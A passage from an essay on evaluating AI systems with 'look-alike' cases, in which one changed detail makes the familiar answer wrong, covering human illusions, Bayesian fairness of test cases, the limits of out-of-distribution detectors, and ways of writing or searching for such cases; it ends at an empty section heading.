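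The third condition excludes errors unrelated to the prototype, such as treating the look-alike patient for pneumonia when the prototype is a heart attack. In a well-built test such errors can be rare. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, studied questions like "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People tend to answer "two", although the biblical character was Noah. In one experiment, 200 people each saw 20 altered questions with four options: the familiar answer, another wrong answer, "don't know", and a statement that the question couldn't be answered in this form. On average they chose the familiar answer 10.5 times and the other wrong answer less than once. Blind guessing would have produced the two about equally often. When the researchers left out questions on facts that a participant didn't know, the share of familiar answers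 fell only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance wasn't the main cause either.

The last condition excludes failures in which the answer contains a warning. A solver that writes "give the drug, but have someone confirm the scan first" has probably made the same false match, but the reader has a chance to catch the mistake. Lower confidence than on the control case also counts as a warning, and so does a request for help. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't count, and neither does mentioning the tear but dismissing it as an old finding. Wu and colleagues usefully label answers that never raise the problem separately from answers that raise it and go ahead anyway. An answer of the second kind is still a silent failure if the reader gets no reason to hold back.

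### Failures that resemble it

**Ambiguous questions.** In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but they loosened the scoring after finding that some altered riddles also had a valid trick answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) reworded a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended answer that was logically sound.

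*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes another remedy, adding instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". This settles the ambiguity but also hints that a simple solution exists, much as asking for the shortest win did in the chess experiments. The paper also has a good example of an unambiguous question, a puzzle stating that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual population growth.

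Researchers can fool an image classifier by altering a picture so slightly that its meaning stays the same but the model's answer changes. In a look-alike case, the right answer changes but the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defending image classifiers against the first problem made the second worse, because the defended models had learned to ignore small changes, including some that altered the right answer. A good score for resisting imperceptible changes therefore doesn't show that a model handles look-alikes well.

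A confident error on a plainly foreign input doesn't count as this failure. A system that reads human chest scans may also be confidently wrong about a scan of a horse, but that scan isn't a near-copy of a familiar case with one detail changed. Earlier research that Speckmann and Unkelbach review shows that the resemblance matters. People answered a question about Moses and the ark as if it had named Noah, but the error disappeared when the question named Nixon instead.

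**Invented facts.** Inventing a fact is a different failure from a false match, since a language model can make up a laboratory value or a court case without matching anything to a prototype. The two can occur together, as when a solver recommends the drug and writes that the aorta looked normal. It makes sense to count the false match if the four conditions hold, and to record the invention separately.

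**Valid but second-best solutions.** A case counts as a look-alike only if the familiar answer is wrong. The chess problem with the smothered mate doesn't qualify, because that solution was valid, only slower or less elegant.

### Is the familiar answer simply a good bet?

Cases that only look familiar are rare, so a solver that always gives the familiar answer will nearly always be right. The detail that makes a case different could also be a mistake. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) uses the sentence "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which readers often take to be missing the word "to". They are weighing how likely each intended message is against how easily it could have been garbled into the sentence they see. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the same reasoning to "More students have been to Russia than I have",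 which people tend to accept although the comparison makes no sense. A model that gives the trick answer to a riddle without a trick may in effect be treating the change that removed the trick as a typing error.

Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whether one calls this pattern matching or rational inference, the models don't evaluate whether the content calls for a trick. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a solver that evaluated the content properly might still choose the familiar answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach provide more helpful evidence, at least about people. Their participants could say on every question that it couldn't be answered, so they didn't need to guess at an intended meaning, yet they still gave the familiar answer most of the time. In another experiment, offering up to €12 for correct answers reduced the familiar answers only from 9.6 to 8.1 out of 20.

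Arithmetic can settle the objection for any particular case. Suppose that 1 in 200 patients who look like the heart-attack prototype has a dissection (a figure chosen for easy sums). Of 20,000 such patients, 100 have a dissection and 19,900 don't. Suppose also that the scan report describes a tear for every dissection patient and, because of misread or misfiled scans, for 1 in 400 of the others. There are then 100 true reports of a tear and about 50 false ones. A patient whose report describes a tear therefore has about a 67% chance of having a dissection, so a solver that still answers "heart attack" has misread the case.

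If false reports are much more common, at 1 in 20, there are 995 of them. The tear is then only 20 times more likely in look-alikes, and the chance of a dissection is 100 in 1,095, or about 9%. The familiar answer is still more likely to be right, but confidence in it should fall from 99.5% to about 91%. A solver that remains 99.5% sure has ignored the evidence, even though its answer is the right one.

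In general, the odds that a case is a look-alike are the odds before seeing the feature, here 1 to 199, multiplied by how many times more likely the feature is in look-alikes than in other cases. This gives about 2 to 1 in the first example and 1 to 10 in the second. The odds are even when the feature is 199 times more likely in look-alikes.

Real clinical signs are often weaker than that. *Consideration of Two Cases of Ascending Aortic Dissection* cites a study in which 30% of patients with a dissection near the heart had a weak or missing pulse, for example in one arm. For this sign to be 400 times more likely in a dissection than in a heart attack, only about 1 in 1,300 heart-attack patients could have it. For it to be 20 times more likely, about 1 in 67 could. Other diseases also narrow the arteries of the arm, so 20 is probably closer to the truth than 400. A case that relied on a weak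 pulse alone would therefore be unfair, even though it would look decisive to its writer.

The starting probability matters just as much. *Screening, Evaluation, and Early Management of Acute Aortic Dissection in the ED* estimates that about 1 in 10,000 emergency patients has a dissection. At that rate, even a feature 400 times more likely with dissection than without it would raise the probability only to about 4%. The right starting probability is the rate among patients who resemble the prototype, not among all emergency patients. A test writer will rarely know that rate precisely, so it is safer to choose a feature strong enough that the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off.

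### Which cases a fair test may include

A test case is fair if the familiar answer would still be wrong were look-alikes only as common as they are in ordinary work. Their rate in the test is irrelevant because, even if half the cases are look-alikes, a solver that doesn't know this has no reason to expect so many.

One way to strengthen a feature is to make a mistake in the notes less likely, for example by adding that a second radiologist has confirmed the scan report. The same sentence should appear in the control case, or it will give the answer away. Chen and colleagues instead kept only cases in which the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses were within half a percentage point of each other. That largely answers the objection, but a prototype that is no more likely than the alternative may do little to mislead the system.

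Cases with only a weak sign that they differ from the familiar one can test whether a system's confidence falls, provided graders don't count the familiar answer as an error. Cases with no such sign don't belong in the test. *Type-A aortic dissection manifesting as acute inferior myocardial infarction* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes two patients whose dissections were found only during catheterisation for an apparent heart attack. If nothing available beforehand pointed to a dissection, "heart attack" was a reasonable but wrong judgement.

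All of this assumes that the two errors are equally bad. If giving the drug to a dissection patient is ten times as harmful as withholding it from a heart-attack patient, the break-even point falls from 199 to about 20. At a 9% chance of dissection, "heart attack" is still the right answer to "What is most likely?", but giving the drug is no longer clearly the right answer to "What should you do?" A tester has to decide which question to ask and, if it is the second, make clear how harmful each error would be. The difference in harm can also favour the familiar answer. Opening the chest of someone with a healthy aorta is dangerous, so even a 67% chance of dissection wouldn't justify surgery without another look at the scan.

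The best action is often that second look, which may take a radiologist only a few minutes. If a test offers only the drug and surgery, solvers can't choose it. They should be able to answer "check first", and the control cases will show whether they do so only when there is something to check.

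## Why standard tests on unfamiliar data miss these cases

Existing tests can't replace fair look-alike cases, even though those cases take a lot of work to write. Engineers can fit many AI systems with an alarm for inputs unlike the training data, and almost every system comes with an accuracy figure from a large set of ordinary cases. A system can have an alarm that works well and a high accuracy figure, and still fail on every look-alike case it meets.

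### How a detector flags an unfamiliar input

Most research on these alarms, known as *out-of-distribution detection*, uses image classifiers. A classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called internal features, and uses them to assign a probability to each label. A detector computes one score for how unfamiliar the picture is from either the features or the probabilities.

The simplest score is the classifier's highest label probability. The detector treats a picture as familiar if the classifier gives 98% to "cat", and as unfamiliar if no label gets more than 30%. Other detectors measure how far the picture's features lie from those of the training examples. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the nearest class and gives more weight to differences in directions where the features normally vary little.

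The tester then chooses a threshold, often one that lets 95% of ordinary inputs through, and the detector flags everything beyond it. To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot the share of foreign inputs flagged against the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

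Detectors do much better on inputs that differ greatly from the training data than on inputs that resemble it. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows some of their results for one classifier, ViT-B/16. "Near" images belong to new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images belong to new classes that don't.

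| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near images accepted | Far images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.735 | 0.860 | 82% | 52% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.790 | 0.927 | 66% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance plus Shin and Kim's signal | 0.809 | 0.925 | 64% | 28% |

The last two columns use the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. Shin and Kim's signal measures how unusual an image is using only the 16 directions most active for the predicted class. It raised the AUROC for near images in all 126 combinations of detector and classifier they tried, but in this example the threshold still accepted nearly two-thirds of the near images.

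### Why a look-alike passes

Shin and Kim explain that far images fail to activate many of the features typical of the predicted class, while near images activate them much as ordinary images do. To see how much this matters, suppose, as a simplification, that the 768 features of ViT-B/16 vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary image is then the sum of 768 squared deviations, which averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39.

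A foreign image that shifts every feature by only half a standard deviation adds 768 × 0.25 = 192 to this sum. A look-alike that shifts a single feature by five standard deviations adds only 25. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the detector would flag more than 99% of the foreign images but only about 16% of the look-alikes. A detector that used only that one feature would catch nearly all the look-alikes, but its builder would need to know in advance which feature was decisive.

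Real features aren't independent, and they may not respond to the decisive feature at all. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves a result of this kind for systems that predict the outcome of an action. If a change in the action greatly changes the real outcome but hardly changes the prediction, the prediction can be badly wrong and still pass a check for unfamiliar outcomes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) identifies "hard" foreign inputs for systems that match images to written descriptions. Any threshold guaranteed to accept ordinary images at a given rate accepts these inputs at nearly the same rate.

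*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector built from a language model's internal activity on business news. The detector had to flag science and technology articles as foreign. Those it most confidently accepted as business news were mostly financial stories, often about technology companies. These could fairly be called business news, and such ambiguity is common in near cases.

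### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

In their position paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better scores won't solve the problem. They point out that a classifier's confidence shows how strongly it favors one of its own labels over the others, and that distance shows whether its features for an input are unusual. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn how to tell.

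In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance picked out the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. A dog looks nothing like a truck to a person, so testers can't rely entirely on what looks similar to them to predict what a network will confuse.

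Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. When set to accept 95% of ordinary images, detectors based on the model's highest probability accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign images across 14 image models and three sets of foreign images. With the largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, they still accepted between 45% and 56%.

Li and colleagues traced the errors of distance-based detectors to two main causes. Sometimes the features don't contain the information needed to tell familiar images from foreign ones. Even a simple classifier trained on features from both couldn't fully separate them, although it had foreign examples that a real detector's designer wouldn't have. In other cases the information is there but irrelevant features obscure it, as in the calculation above. When they kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance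 rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others.

They also found problems with the usual remedies. Combining confidence with distance doesn't help when familiar and foreign inputs have overlapping features. Some methods measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, but that uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulates, even though foreign inputs remain just as foreign. Adding a label for "anything else" works only if the training examples for that label resemble the foreign inputs the model later receives. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

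Some of the evidence in the position paper is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that detectors for a language model trained on one set of sentence pairs accepted about 95% of the pairs from another set, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly, which would have made an alarm on them unnecessary.

### Replies and later evidence

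Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues by showing that a badly built test can also make a detector look worse than it is. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector meant to flag memos as unfamiliar had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The training data had included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. For three other document types, also held out of training, it was between 0.82 and 0.89.

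These figures suggest that detectors can sometimes catch near cases well. In a second collection, however, every detector performed close to chance on posts about Macintosh hardware, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60. Balachandran also agrees with the position paper's central point. Across 19 correctly built tests, a method trained with the right labels could nearly always tell familiar inputs from foreign ones, while detectors trained without those labels did worse.

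A detector is also right not to flag a look-alike case if the training data contained similar cases. The near images in the experiments above belong to classes for which the classifier has no label, so they are only a rough guide to cases where the system has the right answer available but gives a wrong one.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that detectors trained on examples of foreign data mostly learn to recognise the particular dataset they were trained on. On ImageNet classifiers, a simple detector trained on the classifier's features reached an AUROC of 0.989 on new images from the foreign dataset used in training, and 0.917 on a foreign dataset it hadn't seen. On CIFAR-100, a smaller benchmark, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 from a score that needed no foreign data. Someone who trains a detector on one batch of look-alikes should therefore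 test it on others with a different decisive feature.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector can be excellent at spotting unfamiliar inputs but of little use for spotting errors. In 2023, Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs was a poor basis for monitors meant to stop unsafe predictions. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguished changes that introduce a new class from changes that leave the correct label unchanged. They noted that for catching failures under both kinds of change, complex detectors did about as well as the model's highest class probability, or worse.

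More recently, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reported similar results after testing whether 19 existing methods could pick out a classifier's wrong answers on distorted or unusual pictures. On ViT-B/16, the classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.854, while the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.423, which is worse than guessing. Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, combines the highest probability with a distance from training examples of the predicted class. It scored 0.855 on ViT-B/16, though it helped more on classifiers whose confidence was less informative.

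Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch confident errors on an input that is "genuinely typical of an incorrect class", which is close to a definition of a look-alike case.

More accurate classifiers don't necessarily make better detectors either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and declined slightly above that.

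### How an average hides the failure

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, of which 50 are look-alikes, and states 99% confidence on every case.

| Cases | Number | Answered correctly | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,950 | 9,900 | 99.5% | 99% |
| Look-alike | 50 | 0 | 0% | 99% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% | 99% |

Overall accuracy is 99% and overall calibration is perfect, as in the smaller example in the first section, because slight underconfidence on the ordinary cases exactly cancels extreme overconfidence on the look-alikes. Its confidence is the same for every answer, so it predicts errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

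A random test will often miss the problem entirely. If 1 case in 200 is a look-alike, a random test of 200 items has about a 37% chance of containing none (0.995^200) and about the same chance of containing exactly one. With only one, the tester would see a single wrong answer, probably alongside one or two ordinary errors, and would have no reason to treat it differently. A larger random test would contain more look-alikes, but they would still lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

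Average accuracy can also rise when the system gets no better at the look-alikes. If a new version makes only 25 errors on the ordinary cases but still fails all 50 look-alikes, its accuracy rises to 99.25%.

Adding a detector might help less than its AUROC suggests, because the AUROC doesn't reflect how rare the foreign cases are. Suppose the look-alikes are as easy to flag as the near images were for the Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16. At the same threshold, the detector would flag 17 of the 50 look-alikes and about 500 ordinary cases. Reviewers would have to check roughly 30 alarms for each look-alike they found, and the detector would miss the other 33 look-alikes.

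It is therefore better to write look-alikes deliberately and to report accuracy and confidence on them separately. The number needed depends on how precisely the tester needs to know the failure rate. Ordinary cases still belong in the test as controls.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Researchers in medical imaging encountered an earlier form of this problem, which they call hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points out that a single label can cover several different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, which may be in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A system can do well on the label as a whole but badly on one of these groups. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

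It describes three ways to find them: adding finer labels to the test data, looking for something the errors have in common, and using an algorithm to group similar images. All three have limits with look-alikes. Finer labels help only if someone has thought of the right subgroup, and searching the errors works only if the test set contains enough look-alikes.

Grouping images by algorithm can miss failures because the networks' features may not show what sets the failing images apart. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task. It also says that distance-based alarms catch obvious outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken, even when these lower performance. Hospital records don't always help either. According to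 *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the groups in which a system fails don't always match the information developers have about patients.

A subgroup may also have a high error rate because its cases are hard in ordinary ways, such as having small or faint tumours, so a tester still needs control cases and knowledge checks. But searching subgroups is a good way to find ideas for test cases, because a group with many similar errors may share a decisive feature that nobody had thought to test.

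### Rewording a question and changing its answer

Testers also often reword questions to see whether a system understands them. Rewording a question should not change the answer, but changing the decisive feature should. The table applies this to the heart-attack patient from the previous section, whose scan report described a normal aorta. It assumes a solver that recognises the heart attack and ignores the scan report.

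| Change to the control case | Right response | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the notes | Still give the drug | Gives the drug, correctly |
| Change "aorta normal" to "tear in the aorta" | Withhold the drug | Gives the drug, wrongly |

The solver passes the rewording test no matter how many versions the test includes. A system that matches the case to a prototype and checks no further details should give the same answer each time.

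In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and had the language model GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One used different words, and the other also described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models, all now well behind the best, averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

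If the new versions kept the same answers and difficulty, part of the original score depended on familiar wording, perhaps because the models had seen the questions during training. But Reddy M and Karmakar don't describe checking this. An indirect description also requires an extra step of reasoning, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with memory. GPT-4o scored higher on its own reworded questions than on the originals (67.7% against 58.8%).

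Some of the figures are also odd. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a fault in collecting the model's answers seems more likely. Without DeepSeek-R1, the averages are 68.0%, 61.0% and 60.2%. The paper also gives two different averages for the original questions, 66.0% in the breakdown by subject and 61.5% in the breakdown by model, and doesn't explain the difference.

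Other studies also find that wording affects accuracy, though not always in the same direction. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording lowered the accuracy of seven models by between 0.9 and 4.4 percentage points and raised an eighth model's accuracy by 3.2 points. The study also reports a stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every rewording correctly. This score exposes unstable answers that an average would hide, but a model's answers can be stable and still wrong if it makes the same mistake on a look-alike every time.

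Rewording is still useful in a test of look-alikes because it can help show whether phrasing caused an error. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), small models did about 8% to 14% better on a set of science questions when the researchers replaced the correct option with the paraphrase that the model rated highest. Some of the original errors evidently came from the wording rather than a lack of knowledge. A tester who sees the familiar wrong answer on a look-alike should therefore try several wordings of both the case and its control. If the error persists in all of them while the control stays correct, awkward phrasing is an unlikely cause.

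*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used both kinds of change. Some mathematics problems were reworded but kept the same answers, while others had different numbers and therefore different answers. A program checked that each rewording contained the same numbers as the original. This check is easy to run and catches some faulty rewordings, but it can't detect a lost "not" or a changed condition. Changing the numbers usually leaves the solution method intact, so a model can still answer correctly by applying the familiar method. Some newer benchmarks of puzzles, mathematics problems and medical cases change a detail that makes the familiar answer or method wrong.

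## Writing look-alike cases and checking that they are fair

Look-alike cases are rare in ordinary data, so a tester usually has to write them. The work needs a few practitioners, meaning people who do the job that the cases describe. It goes roughly in this order:

1. List the system's likely prototypes, using the material it learned from, the cases that fill an ordinary working day, and reports of past incidents.
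2. Ask practitioners which other conditions people mistake for each prototype, and how they tell them apart.
3. Name the decisive feature and write down why it rules out the usual response.
4. Take an ordinary case and change as little as possible to make the look-alike. The unchanged version is the control case.
5. Write the knowledge check.
6. Have practitioners who didn't write the cases answer them without seeing the intended answers.
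7. Discard any case whose answer they dispute.
8. Keep the finished set private.

Few testers can see a commercial language model's training data, but the standard manuals in a field are a reasonable substitute. The list of prototypes drawn from them is only a guess until the system has answered the control cases.

### An air conditioner that seems to need refrigerant

An air conditioner circulates a refrigerant, which condenses to a liquid in the outdoor coil, flows through a pipe called the liquid line, and boils in the indoor coil, where it absorbs heat. The prototype case is a refrigerant leak, where the usual response is to repair the leak and add more refrigerant.

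A blockage in the liquid line, such as a clogged filter, causes many of the same symptoms as a refrigerant leak, because both leave too little refrigerant reaching the indoor coil. Tomczyk (2019), in *Tips for Troubleshooting Air Conditioning Systems, Part 2*, warns that technicians can confuse the two faults. Condenser subcooling distinguishes them. It is how far the liquid leaving the outdoor coil has cooled below the temperature at which it condensed, normally 6 to 10°F. Subcooling is low after a leak because the outdoor coil holds little liquid, and high with a blockage because liquid collects in the coil and cools further.

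All three versions below describe a home air conditioner that cools poorly and has no storage tank for refrigerant. Each asks what the technician should do next.

| Version | Other readings | Subcooling | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control case | Low pressure in the indoor coil, unusually warm vapour leaving it, low compressor current, bubbles in the liquid line | 2°F | Find and repair the leak, then add refrigerant |
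| Look-alike case | The same | 18°F | Look for a blockage in the liquid line and add no refrigerant |
| Knowledge check | Low compressor current | 18°F | Look for a blockage in the liquid line and add no refrigerant |

Only one number differs between the first two versions. If the notes also gave the liquid temperature, that would have to change too, because technicians use it to calculate subcooling. The wrong answer does some harm, because extra refrigerant won't clear the blockage and will leave the system overfilled once someone clears it.

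The knowledge check is harder to write than it looks. If it gives only the subcooling, the fault could just as well be too much refrigerant. Adding a low compressor current rules that out, because too much refrigerant raises the current. Low current also occurs after a leak, but it suggests one much less strongly than the full set of readings does.

The missing storage tank also matters, because a blockage in a system with a tank may leave subcooling normal or only a little high, according to ACHR News' *Systematic Troubleshooting of a Restricted Liquid Line*. If the blockage comes before the tank, the fault can look like too much refrigerant. ACHR News' *Don't Mistake a Restricted Liquid Line for an Overcharge* lists a subcooling of 45°F for one such system. A test writer working from a textbook summary might not know to ask about the tank, as a technician would.

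### Where cases can come from

An expert who writes a case from scratch can choose exactly which confusion it tests. But this is slow, and the chess experiments showed that experts can badly misjudge which problems will fool their peers.

Editing existing cases is quicker than writing new ones. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers made small changes to test items from ten language datasets they knew well, usually in a way that changed the right answer. An item and its altered versions form a *contrast set*. In one, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the final phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Edits to sentence structure, like this one, took about 15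 minutes each.

The models of the time scored lower on the altered items in all ten datasets, by up to 26 points. On the sentence-structure items, the program got both versions right only 17% of the time. It seems to have attached the phrase to whichever word it was generally biased toward, regardless of what the phrase meant.

Contrast sets aren't always look-alike cases. Changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a caption changes whether it fits the picture, but the original wording may not trigger a familiar response. Contrast sets also lack knowledge checks. Their great advantage is that nearly everything stays the same between versions, including quirks of wording that a solver might otherwise use to tell them apart.

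Language models can draft cases far faster than people, but the share of usable drafts varies a lot. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a model edited papers to make their reasoning unsound. Annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits did so, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi asked six models, most of them small, to make the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a specified different option correct. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts counted as valid. In one failed attempt, one model changed a patient with a bowel disease from a man to a woman, which did not change the correct answer.

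The 25.3% figure probably understates how well models can write look-alikes. The specified option was the first one that differed from the model's original answer, and for some of those options there may be no small change to the case that would make them correct. An attempt also counted as valid only if the same model then switched to the new answer, so a model that wrote an excellent look-alike but still gave its original answer would have failed. The judging was automatic, with no clinicians involved. Whatever the true rate, a person still has to check each draft, because a model that shares the blind spot under test may record the wrong answer as the correct one.

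Real near-misses, such as the missed dissections in the Swedish hospital records, are useful because they fooled someone competent. But whoever writes up such a case usually knows how it ended, and may make the overlooked detail more prominent than it was at the time. A well-known incident may also be in a language model's training data, along with its explanation. It is safer to borrow the decisive feature and write a new case around it.

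For most testers, I would expect near-misses and practitioners to supply the best decisive features, and small edits the best pairs.

### Searching for confident errors

These sources all depend on someone guessing what will fool the system. The alternative is to search for cases the system gets wrong with high confidence, which researchers often call "unknown unknowns".

*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes an early example, a game for finding hate speech that a web-page classifier had passed as harmless. Fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. The researchers instead paid people to hunt for misses. A player submitted a web address, saw the classifier's verdict immediately, and earned up to 50 cents if trusted reviewers agreed that the verdict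 was wrong. The payment was larger when the classifier had been more confident in its error.

The game took several attempts to design. At first, players had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Once they could see the verdict immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Giving each type of error its own task made both problems easier to control.

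In the final version, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were about 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been completely confident. These percentages don't measure how often the classifiers failed in ordinary use, because the players were looking for failures.

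*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm to choose which cases people should check. The algorithm takes the cases a system has confidently put in one class and groups them by similar features and confidence. It then repeatedly picks a group and draws a case from it, and a person gives the correct label.

The algorithm picks the group with the highest score, which is the group's average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few draws. The bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of draws and n is the number from that group. Suppose ten draws from one group have produced four errors, and two draws from another have produced none. Ignoring labelling costs and an adjustment for cases already used, the first group scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and the second scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The algorithm draws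 next from the second group, because two draws are too few to rule it out.

In one experiment, the system had learned from pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, so it tended to label white dogs as cats. The algorithm drew most of its pictures from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few from groups of white cats. It did better than choosing pictures at random, those least like the training data, or those the system was least sure about.

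This method has limits for testing look-alikes. Its threshold for a "confident" prediction was only 65%. It relies on errors clustering in groups that the available features can describe, and it can only search cases that someone has already collected, which may include no look-alikes.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. An algorithm first learns readable rules that approximate when the system is confident, and people then try to contradict a rule. This comes closest to writing look-alikes by hand, because a rule such as "low pressure and warm vapour mean a leak" is nearly a written-out prototype, and a counterexample has to match it.

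Newer methods often use language models to do the search. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) gave people or GPT-3.5 confident errors made by smaller models and asked them to explain each error, guess what other errors there might be and write new examples. Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22%, compared with 16% for the examples people wrote. However, many of the original errors came from rewordings that left the right answer unchanged, so they weren't look-alikes. Examples that are useful for training may also be too ambiguous for a test.

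*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that alternates between exploring new topics and writing variations on questions the tested model got wrong. The question-writing model can run code or search the web to check the answers. To work out what a group of failures has in common, the method compares some of them with the most similar questions the tested model got right. This comparison is a rough control, though nobody wrote the questions as pairs.

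Other search methods find text similar to passages that have already caused errors, as in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025), or train the questioner. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner trained by trial and error found 126 failures in models that answer questions about images, compared with 109 for the best alternative.

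Most of these newer methods look for any wrong answer, whether or not the model is confident in it. Confidence may not help them much in finding errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence could identify its wrong answers to questions that depended on a definition it hadn't been given. The AUROC was 0.617 overall, and 0.463, no better than guessing, when the question gave a common word a new meaning. These questions wouldn't be fair look-alikes, because nothing in them revealed the new meaning, but the results suggest that a search for errors needs someone to supply the right answers.

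A search will also turn up flukes. If a system gives a random wrong answer 5% of the time, a search through 1,000 cases it can handle will find about 50 apparent failures, but on a second try the system will get only two or three of them wrong again. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which searches for failures in systems that predict the results of actions, therefore retests the selected failures independently.

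Even failures that survive a retest aren't a fair basis for comparing systems, because they were picked for fooling one of those systems. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing, apart from a few early trials to see which kinds of change were worth pursuing. A tester can likewise use a search for failures to work out what the errors have in common, then write new cases without looking at the system's answers.

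### What can make a case unfair

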